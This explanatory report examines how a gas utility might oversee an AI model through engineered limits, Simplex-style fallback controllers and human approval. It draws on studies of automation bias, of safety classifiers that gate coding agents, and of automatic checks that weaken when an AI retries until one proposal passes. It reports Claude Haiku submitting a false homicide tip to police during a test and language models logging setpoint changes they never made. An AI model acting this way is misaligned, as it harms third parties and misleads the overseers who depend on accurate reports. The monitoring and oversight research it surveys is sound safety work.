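The Korean safety layer could block a command but could not run the plant. Run-time assurance adds a second controller that can take over. The standard version is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says engineers first proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. *GURU* (2026) traces it to work by Sha in 2001 and describes later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

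The architecture has three parts. A complex controller, which may use AI, normally runs the equipment because it performs better. A safe controller does something much simpler, such as closing a valve, and engineers can verify that it works. A decision module watches the equipment and switches to the safe controller while recovery is still possible.

Suppose the pressure at station 14 must stay below 4 bar, could rise by 0.01 bar a second, and would keep rising for the 20 seconds the valve takes to close. The decision module has to switch by 3.8 bar, because the pressure may rise another 0.2 bar before the valve shuts. Below 3.8 bar, the AI can choose any setpoint.

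*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose of engineered limits is to restrict the complex controller's authority rather than to make the controller fully verifiable. Engineers therefore don't have to show that the AI always makes good choices, and the utility could replace the AI model without repeating the whole safety argument. This is a major advantage over graded approval, in which each model update restarts the count of error-free trials.

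In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex design for mobile robots. The design kept the robots safe when the researchers introduced faults and when a controller that had learned by imitation was driving. It is cautious, because the complex controller may operate only where engineers have proved that the safe controller can recover, and that region is often smaller than the truly safe one. The utility might therefore lose some efficiency by avoiding pressures that are in fact harmless.

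The safe controller and the decision module must also differ enough from the AI that they are unlikely to fail from the same fault. *GURU* cites operating experience with digital controls at nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is a software fault that affects every identical copy. The usual defense is different designs. At station 14, a mechanical shut-off valve with its own pressure connection would be a better backup than a second copy of the same software.

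Automatic checks become weaker if an AI system can keep trying until something passes. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) allowed repeated attempts but limited their number. Their software simulated each plan from a language model, sent the model an explanation of any failure and prompted it for another plan. If no plan passed within the limit, a cautious backup policy or a human operator would take over. In 180 randomly generated planning problems, two OpenAI models always produced a valid plan within five retries.

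Retries are risky when the check itself is imperfect. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe actions. If every proposal is unsafe and the check's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in k attempts is

**1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ**

This probability is 40 percent after 10 attempts and 92 percent after 50. It rises even if the AI has no bad intentions, as long as it is allowed to retry. Wan and colleagues propose working out the whole set of acceptable actions before looking at any proposal, so that further proposals cannot improve the odds. A fixed pressure limit already has this property.

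Their second result is about stuck sensors and similar problems. Suppose two situations require different decisions but look alike. Let α be the chance that the check accepts something unsafe, β the chance that it fails to allow a useful action, and δ how easily the evidence distinguishes the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). Then

**α + β + δ ≥ 1**

If a stuck sensor gives the same reading as a healthy one, and there is no other evidence, δ is 0. A check that accepts dangerous actions no more than 5 percent of the time must then block useful ones at least 95 percent of the time. This limit applies to any check based on the same evidence, so it should also apply to a dispatcher looking at the same screen. A second sensor can solve the problem because it raises δ, which better software or a more careful dispatcher cannot do.

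### From advice to direct control in industry

Google moved from human approval to engineered limits several years before language models reached industrial plants. In 2016, it introduced an AI system that recommended ways to cool its data centers with less energy, which human operators vetted and carried out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned useful practices from the system but found that following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centers.

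Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and chose the most efficient actions that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Software checked the rest against constraints the operators had written, and the local control system then checked them against its own. If the AI broke a constraint, the controls automatically switched to a neutral state. The operators supervised the system without approving each action, and could return to the older rule-based controls at any time.

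Google deliberately kept the AI within narrower operating limits than it could have used, which gave up some possible savings. The improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. This is a good precedent for the method but a weaker one for gas networks, because a data center cooling failure mainly threatens servers and the services that run on them.

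AI has since taken direct control of more hazardous processes. In October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were controlling the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Payne (2025) reports in *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco* that the company trained and evaluated the agents on a simulator before connecting them to the plant's control system, and that it extended their control in three phases. Cook (2025) reports in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* that the plant now uses 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5 percent less power. Operators also intervene less often.

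Other companies are moving in the same direction. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) covers a system for the petrochemical producer Borouge. The company release *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行* (PR Newswire, 2026) describes a Chinese petrochemical plant's progress towards autonomous operation with a model from the automation company SUPCON.

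These announcements come mostly from companies that sell or use the systems, and energy savings are weak evidence of safety. A better measure would be how often each plant's protection layers intervened before and after the AI took control. Xia's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, describes prototypes that combine language models with simulated equipment. It still lists the need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions as a limitation.

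### Decisions with no number to limit

Engineered limits work best when the danger can be measured, as pressure and temperature can. An interlock cannot check a recommendation such as "The visit can wait until Thursday" because it contains no value to compare with a safe maximum. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in cloud computing. Run-time safeguards usually protect continuous processes, where engineers can define the forbidden states exactly. When the decision is a single change whose safety depends on its meaning, software can strictly enforce the approval procedure but can assess the change itself only probabilistically.

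Dispatch also has no obvious safe state. A shut-off valve can close whenever the pressure is uncertain, but the utility can't send a crew for every uncertain recommendation, because sending crew 6 to station 14 may delay its visit to a worse leak.

The nearest equivalent to a safe controller is the original inspection schedule. Software could let the assistant move visits earlier but never more than a week later, and could forbid any delay while there is an open leak or a reported smell. It can enforce these rules as strictly as it enforces a pressure limit. But someone still has to choose the maximum delay, and the right choice depends on how quickly a hidden fault might develop. Atmos had a three-year deadline for a leak in Jackson, and software that enforced it perfectly would not have prevented the explosions.

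Deferrals can also undermine the engineered limits themselves. Chambers gives the standard formula for a device whose dangerous faults stay hidden until someone tests it:

**average PFD = λT/2**

Here λ is the number of dangerous hidden faults per year and T is the time between tests in years. Suppose the relief valve in the earlier table develops such a fault once every 50 years, so λ is 0.02. With yearly tests, its PFD is 0.01, as in the table. If the assistant keeps recommending that the test be delayed, and the interval grows to five years, the PFD rises to 0.05. The accident frequency then rises from 0.00005 to 0.00025 a year, two and a half times the utility's limit, even though the assistant has sent no commands to the station.

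The tank that overflowed at Buncefield had an independent switch to stop the flow at a high level, but the switch was not working. A company that relies on engineered limits therefore has to prevent the assistant from changing their test dates at least as carefully as it protects the setpoints.

Automatic checks on the advice itself could help with other deferrals, much as software already reviews some actions by coding agents. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test such checks for industrial language models. The AI must submit a structured record of the proposed action, the evidence for it, its authority to act and whether anyone could reverse the result. Software then checks that the evidence is valid, the action follows the plant's procedures and the AI has the necessary authority, and it also checks what a simulation predicts would happen. A proposal that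 fails any of these tests is ineligible.

The framework also treats "verify," "hold" and "escalate" as valid answers when the evidence is poor or the AI lacks authority. At station 14, software could enforce the second-gauge requirement for deferrals and have the assistant request a reading. This would catch many stuck sensors without relying on the dispatcher's attention. But the software can confirm only that the second reading exists and agrees with the first. To confirm that a worn regulator will last until Thursday, the utility would need a good model of how regulators wear out. Misra and colleagues have so far built test cases for two kinds of chemical equipment, a reactor and a distillation column, and they say accountable human approval remains necessary.

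The utility can also make a wrong deferral less dangerous. The gas alarms that the NTSB recommended for homes could warn residents of a leak even if the assistant and the dispatcher had both dismissed it. But an alarm still relies on people to leave the house and call for help. Under LOPA's rules, residents who have never practiced this would not count as a protection layer, although an alarm would clearly be better than nothing. For the decision about Thursday, supporters of engineered limits have to choose between keeping the original visit and relying on a dispatcher with better evidence.

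## Whether human approvers catch wrong recommendations

All three views leave some decisions to a dispatcher, but they differ on how reliably the dispatcher will catch errors. In experiments, reviewers have caught from 14 to 97 percent of wrong AI outputs. Most of these reviewers were doing work quite unlike gas maintenance, but the differences between the studies suggest when a dispatcher's approval would protect people.

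### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a computer, and in manual mode it asks the user to approve commands one at a time. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

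The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6 percent), the source of the 14 percent catch rate in the earlier examples. An automatic classifier, which decides whether to block each action before it happens, stopped 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The published totals also show how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
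|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16. A person who reviewed only what the classifier allowed would have added very little protection, because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

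The testers also did worse later in sessions. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The drop is still worrying for a policy of requiring approval for every recommendation, because a dispatcher who spent 48 seconds on each, as in the earlier example, would finish the fiftieth after 40 minutes.

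Claude Code users approve 97 percent of individual permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39 percent of them. Some of those rejections presumably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people will reject a request when it is large enough to think about. Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

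The company also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of sessions that used the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

13.6 percent is probably too low for a dispatcher. The testers were working with unfamiliar code in a test environment, had no personal stake in what happened to it, and were answering prompts that interrupted another task. A dispatcher knows the stations, treats approval as part of the job and would have to live with the consequences of an explosion. However, the testers' task was easier in one respect, because the command on their screen was obviously dangerous and most wrong deferrals are not.

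The company that ran the experiment also sells the classifier. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests lead to unsafe clicking, but points out that the classifier still lets through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which is close to the case for engineered limits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An engineer who gets one such request a week is in a very different position from a tester facing the fiftieth prompt of the day.

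### Experts reviewing their own kind of work

Automation bias seems to depend heavily on who is reviewing and why. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did a realistic version of their own work, and the four that found no evidence of bias were all of this kind.

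The most encouraging result for plant work comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, inspected 200 images of circuit boards. An AI system gave each board a quality score, and workers chosen at random also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. In a repeat of the test, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays.

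Other experts have done much worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 young members of the public identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst.

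| Study | Reviewers | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Radiologists with little, moderate and long experience | 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Online workers; tutors | 24.5%; 34.0% |
| Senoner and colleagues | Radiologists with a score; with a heatmap as well | 57.7%; 50.8% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Public; cadets (adjusted estimates) | 82%; 92% |
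| Senoner and colleagues | Factory workers with a score; with a heatmap as well | 86.4%; 96.9% |

Experience helped the radiologists who read mammograms, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Without a wrong suggestion, they rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly. Expertise alone therefore can't explain the factory workers' success. The workers could also compare each board with a picture of a faultless one, which makes a missing component fairly easy to confirm. A faint shadow on an X-ray is harder to resolve by looking again. A dispatcher with a second gauge would be more like the factory workers than the radiologists.

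The factory result also has limits, because about 14 percent of the boards were defective, more than the workers would normally see, and the researchers excluded people who had approved every board. That exclusion makes sense in a study of heatmaps, but a utility would want to know about a dispatcher who approved everything. Workers with only a score found 82.0 percent of the defects, while the AI alone would have found 92.9 percent, because the workers overruled some of its correct warnings. Workers with the heatmap found 93.0 percent. A high catch rate for the AI's errors is therefore not enough if reviewers also introduce new errors.

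The cadets' result is promising, but it came from unusually favorable conditions. All participants identified the aircraft before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all the easier trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The table instead gives the study's estimates for trials in which the advice was wrong. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when they learned that their adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way, while the difference was very small for the public.

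Military training may explain some of the difference, but so may timing, since the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

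People who look for AI errors may also judge them by how dangerous they seem. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three laboratory experiments in which participants rated a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. Participants were told that the AI could only detect people, not judge danger. In the first experiment, 33 participants still gave it an average of 36 out of 100 when it missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks close to the train, and 82 when the person was far away and off the tracks. These were ratings rather than approvals, but a dispatcher with the same habit would be alert to an obvious threat and more forgiving of an error that looked harmless, as the sentence about station 14 does.

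Control-room studies are closer to the case of physical equipment, but most have not tested whether people catch wrong advice. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 participants, mainly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Four groups of 23 had different levels of support, and one group had an AI system to help them respond to faults such as a failed pressure controller. The study measured how quickly and accurately participants recovered the plant, not how often they rejected wrong advice. A related paper, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), found that AI support could improve performance and reduce mental workload, but that operators who relied on it too much might understand less of what the plant was doing. That could make it harder for them to notice wrong advice.

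### Why reviewers miss errors

Rare errors are hard to catch, even for people who are looking for them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When only 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 percent of those cells on average, although they knew the proportion beforehand. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. At the gas utility, only 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, so a dispatcher who approves everything will be right 98 percent of the time and may come to expect the next recommendation to be right.

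Adding reviewers can make this worse if they vote. When each person catches a share p of errors independently, a majority of three catches

**p³ + 3p²(1 − p)**

If each of three reviewers catches 40 percent of wrong recommendations, a majority vote catches only 35 percent, because each reviewer misses most of them. If any one reviewer could stop a recommendation, the three would catch 78 percent. The gain would be smaller in practice, because wrong recommendations are rare, which pushes all the reviewers towards the same mistake. A utility that adds a second approver should therefore let that person block a recommendation alone.

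A more accurate assistant can also make people less vigilant. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so clinicians are less able to detect the failures that remain. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work themselves. This doesn't make a more accurate assistant more dangerous overall. If an assistant gets 2 percent of 1,000 recommendations wrong and the dispatcher catches 90 percent of the errors, two get through. If it gets 0.2 percent wrong and the dispatcher catches none, two still get through, but the approval has become a formality.

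According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine describes a case as normal, as the assistant does at station 14. Research on time pressure is less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. Giving a dispatcher more time may therefore achieve little unless the dispatcher has something useful to check.

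The AI's answer can also pull the approver's later judgments towards it (anchoring). A dispatcher who first reads "pressure is normal" may then look for reasons to agree. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes people who had enough information on the screen to see that the automation was wrong but followed it anyway. Drafting has this problem too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which a chatbot's writing help shifted both the opinions in the text and the author's own opinions towards those the model suggested. The supervisor who reads the weekly update may therefore be no better at resisting the assistant than the dispatcher, but a missed error in the update does less harm.

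The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favorably. On many approval screens, "accept" takes one click, while "reject" requires a reason, a new date and perhaps a phone call. A utility could at least make rejecting as easy as accepting.

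Finally, AI assistance can lead reviewers to stop looking at the evidence they need. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a working factory where a robot arm with a camera helped inspect panels for kitchen appliances. The time per check fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at the component 82 percent less often. Looking less is part of the benefit and may be harmless if the camera is good, but an operator who no longer looks is unlikely to notice what the camera has missed. Several operators said they felt less engaged and were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI. At the gas utility, a dispatcher might similarly stop opening the gauge history because the assistant has already summarized it.

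### Remedies that researchers have tested

The evidence that reducing the number of prompts would help reviewers catch errors is indirect. The decline after 50 prompts and the high rejection rate for whole plans both suggest that people review better when they review less, but neither result comes from an experiment comparing reviewers given short queues with reviewers given long ones. Shortening the queue could also make errors more common among the recommendations reviewers see, if the utility removes mostly safe ones.

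Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that it can help people use AI more appropriately and decide more accurately. At station 14, the dispatcher would look at the readings and customer reports, record whether the visit could wait, and only then see the recommendation. If the two disagreed, the case would get a closer look. This takes nearly as much work as deciding without the assistant, so it suits a few dangerous deferrals better than 300 routine ones.

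Explanations help people catch AI errors in some settings and make them miss more in others. The heatmap helped the factory workers catch errors, but the radiologists who had one caught slightly fewer. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, which plausibly explains the mixed results. The station 14 assistant should therefore show the two gauge readings and the date of the last inspection, which the dispatcher can verify, rather than a persuasive paragraph arguing that the regulator is probably fine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation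 bias when a language model was wrong, so fluent text can mislead trained people too.

The assistant could also leave gaps instead of guessing. In *FlowExtract*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) converted factory maintenance flowcharts into a form that software can search. They argue that reviewers find missing content more easily than plausible but wrong content, so a system should propose only what it has good evidence for. By this reasoning, "no reliable reading since Monday" is a safer entry than "pressure is normal." They tested the conversion software rather than the reviewers, so the advice rests on earlier research.

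A larger change would be to stop presenting finished recommendations. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared them with continuous support, in which the AI assists pilots throughout a decision, and its results give reason to doubt that AI support should center on recommendations. In dispatch, the assistant might flag a frozen reading or an unanswered customer report while the dispatcher plans the day, and let the dispatcher choose the date.

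Planting test errors among the recommendations makes errors less rare for approvers. In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical image-labeling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed test images with known answers into the normal work and gave immediate feedback on them. In the normal work, 20 percent of the cells were cancerous. When the test images had the same proportion, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells. When half of the test images were cancerous, people missed fewer in the normal work too, but raised more false alarms. This could be a good trade for dispatch, since a needless trip costs far less than a missed fault.

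The same experiment also asked people for a probability instead of a yes or no. On the less favorable test images, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28 percent of cancerous cells. Combining nine probability estimates and correcting them against the known answers reduced the miss rate to about 9 percent, with a false alarm rate of about 3 percent. But correcting each person's estimates separately raised the individual miss rate to around 60 percent, so this method is of little use to a utility with one dispatcher on duty.

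*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes, but does not test, planting mistakes in AI advice to see whether people notice them. A single drill would measure a dispatcher's attention but might not improve it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that earlier remedies, including training, exposure to automation failures and prompts to verify, had little success. In the labeling experiment, by contrast, feedback continued throughout the work and affected who won prize money. A utility would probably need frequent tests with quick feedback, and software that cancelled each planted deferral before it reached a crew.

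### A field trial for dispatch

A gas utility could measure how often its own dispatchers catch wrong recommendations. It would randomly assign their shifts to either a long queue of all safety-relevant recommendations or a short queue of only the most dangerous ones. Within each queue, some dispatchers would see the AI's recommendation first, while others would see a second gauge reading and record their own judgment before the recommendation appeared. About 2 percent of the recommendations in every group would be planted errors, including some based on stuck sensors. An automatic check would run on the same cases without affecting what the dispatchers saw.

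If a dispatcher approved a planted deferral, the software would keep the original visit. Dispatchers would know that the trial included tests, but not when. Because knowing this might make them more careful, the utility should also count the real errors that passed approval, using the approval ladder's random visits to deferred sites.

To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 50 percent from one of 70 percent, each group in the trial would need about 90 planted errors spread over 4,500 recommendations. Distinguishing 90 from 95 percent would take about 430 planted errors per group, spread over 21,500 recommendations. These are minimums, because decisions by the same dispatcher tend to resemble each other. The trial should also run for several months, since a dispatcher who is alert in the first week may not be alert in the twentieth.

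The utility should record needless trips, the errors dispatchers catch, and how many of those errors the automatic check had missed. In the earlier example, a dispatcher had to catch at least 58 percent of errors to keep the nearest resident's risk below the regulator's limit. If dispatchers with the long queue stayed well above that for months, the utility would have the evidence for universal approval that is now missing. If only those with the short queue did, the utility should grade its approvals. If dispatchers in every group caught few errors, and almost none that the automatic check had missed, the money would be better spent on second gauges and earlier visits.

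## Whether the consequence can be known before the action

A short queue of dangerous recommendations protects the residents near station 14 only if the gas utility can judge what each recommendation could lead to before anyone acts on it. Graded approval depends most on this judgment. Universal approval needs a simpler version, because someone still has to decide which actions are safety-relevant. A pressure limit works even if no one foresaw a command that would exceed it.

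### How many agent actions look irreversible

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by AI agents that businesses built on Anthropic's Claude models. A tool call is a single action that a model takes through other software, such as running a program, looking up a record or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so Claude classified them.

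Only 0.8 percent of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. About 73 percent appeared to involve a person, though involvement does not necessarily mean approval. Anthropic treats that figure as an upper bound because Claude's reports of human involvement were sometimes wrong. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may also come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. The effects of a long task are probably harder to foresee, since each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

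Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Drafting an email is low-stakes only while someone else decides whether to send it. The draft about station 14 was low-stakes because a supervisor would read it first. If the assistant could send the email itself, "pressure at station 14 is normal" might go straight to a resident who had asked about a smell of gas, and a correction could arrive too late.

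Graded approval requires very accurate sorting, although the 0.8 percent figure seems to favor it, since a company could send 8 actions in 1,000 to a person and let the rest through. Suppose that, out of a million calls, an approver sees 8,000, and 1 percent of the others looked reversible but were in fact irreversible. About 9,900 irreversible calls would then go ahead without approval. That is over half of all the irreversible calls, even though the sorting was right about 99 percent of the time.

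Claude also scored each call for risk, from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and for how independently the agent was acting. The table gives average scores for some groups of similar calls.

| What the agents did | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moved containers of metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Responded to fire emergencies and gave fire safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
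| Monitored email and alerted operators to urgent business messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Checked the health and status of computer systems | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The chemicals group is evidence that agents may already be taking part in dangerous physical work, mostly under explicit instructions. Anthropic warns that some of the calls may be simulated, so the group isn't proof that any agent moved real sodium. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, so the overall averages are a weak guide to gas utilities.

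The low scores are harder to trust than the high ones. A score of 1.7 looks reasonable for checking a mailbox, which changes nothing, but if the urgent message is a resident's report of a gas smell and the agent fails to pass it on, the result could be an explosion. Similarly, saving "the visit can wait" in a maintenance record would probably count as reversible, although it could delay a repair.

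### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic ran a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers, invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a false tip, which became a police record. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it "may have information regarding this case". The model also claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

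Anthropic had tried to rule out harmful actions beforehand. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and any destructive submission, but did not forbid filling in and sending forms. To obey the ban on destructive submissions, the model had to recognize that a polite, vague message could do damage in a murder investigation.

The tip did little harm. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact." That is a fair description of what happened, but nobody could have relied on that outcome beforehand. If a detective had read the tip,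 officers might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company called the police nine days later, on October 7. The police, who had known nothing about it, called the delay "unacceptable."

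A rule against sending anything to an outside organization without approval would have stopped the tip without anyone having to predict its effect. It is much easier to tell whether a message leaves the company than whether it will do harm. But the rule would not help at station 14, where the recommendation to defer a visit never leaves the utility.

### A missing record on an airplane

Failing to do paperwork can also have physical effects. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,800 feet near Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The accident did not involve AI.

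The cause went back to the factory, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). In September 2023, Boeing staff removed the four bolts that kept the plug from sliding upward and opened it so that a supplier's workers could replace five faulty rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and required a quality inspection. Nobody created one, and someone closed the plug without the bolts. The inspector who later signed off the area checked only the problems on record, such as the rivets.

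A false record about the same airplane did much less damage. On September 6, a contract mechanic confused the airplane with another and recorded that workers had replaced the rivets. The same day, Boeing's quality staff noted that the rivets were "just painted over," and the job stayed open. An inspector could compare the false entry with the airplane, but had no reason to inspect work that the records did not mention.

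An AI assistant that writes maintenance records could add a false entry or leave out a true one. The language models at the Korean test plant reported setpoint changes they had never made, and a technician could catch a similar false entry by looking at the equipment. An omission would be harder to catch. Suppose a technician at station 14 dictates, "Tested the relief valve, shut the manual valve below it, will finish tomorrow," and the assistant shortens this to "Relief valve tested." If the technician is ill the next day, nobody else knows the manual valve needs reopening, and the station has no working relief valve.

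### Why maintenance errors stay hidden

The door plug came off 108 days after someone closed it without its bolts. Other fittings kept it attached during earlier flights while it moved upward by fractions of an inch. Insulation covered the empty bolt holes, and a routine preflight inspection could not have detected the movement. Each uneventful flight would have looked like evidence that the airplane was sound.

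Errors in standby equipment can stay hidden even longer, because nobody needs the equipment on a normal day. A relief valve blocked by a closed manual valve below it behaves the same as a working one until the pressure rises or someone tests it.

The earlier formula for the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), λT/2, covered faults that develop between tests. If m is the chance that a test itself leaves the device disabled until the next one, the average becomes approximately

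**average PFD ≈ λT/2 + m**

With one dangerous fault every 50 years and yearly tests, the first term is 0.01. If 2 percent of tests end with the manual valve closed, the PFD rises to 0.03. Testing every six months would reduce it only to 0.025, because each extra test is another chance to leave the valve closed. With yearly tests, a second person who checked the valve after each test and caught 90 percent of these errors would reduce the PFD to 0.012. The removal record at Boeing should have triggered this kind of check.

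Hidden errors also make experience a poor guide to consequences. A planner who has seen hundreds of incomplete records and no accident may reasonably conclude that gaps in the records are harmless. If a gap does cause an accident, the accident may happen years later at another site, so the planner may never connect the two.

Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems responded partly with a design that makes this error easier to notice, so nobody has to foresee what a missing record might lead to. Removed bolts hang from cords where workers can see them, and workers can't install the cabin sidewall until extra devices are holding the plug. The companies were still working toward certifying the design in May 2025.

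### Reviewing hazards by type of action

A utility could set its approval levels through a hazard review, in which engineers and operators consider what could go wrong with each type of action and decide how much checking it needs. The main advantage is that nobody has to predict the result of each individual action. If every deferral of a regulator visit needs a dispatcher's approval and a second gauge reading, a stuck sensor that makes one deferral look safe cannot lower the requirement.

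Boeing's rule correctly required a record for opening the plug. But workers had to find that requirement in an instruction more than 50 pages long, which linked to other instructions and had more exceptions than directions about when to create a record. The NTSB concluded that the instruction was not clear enough for workers to apply consistently. Boeing had known of compliance problems with it for at least ten years.

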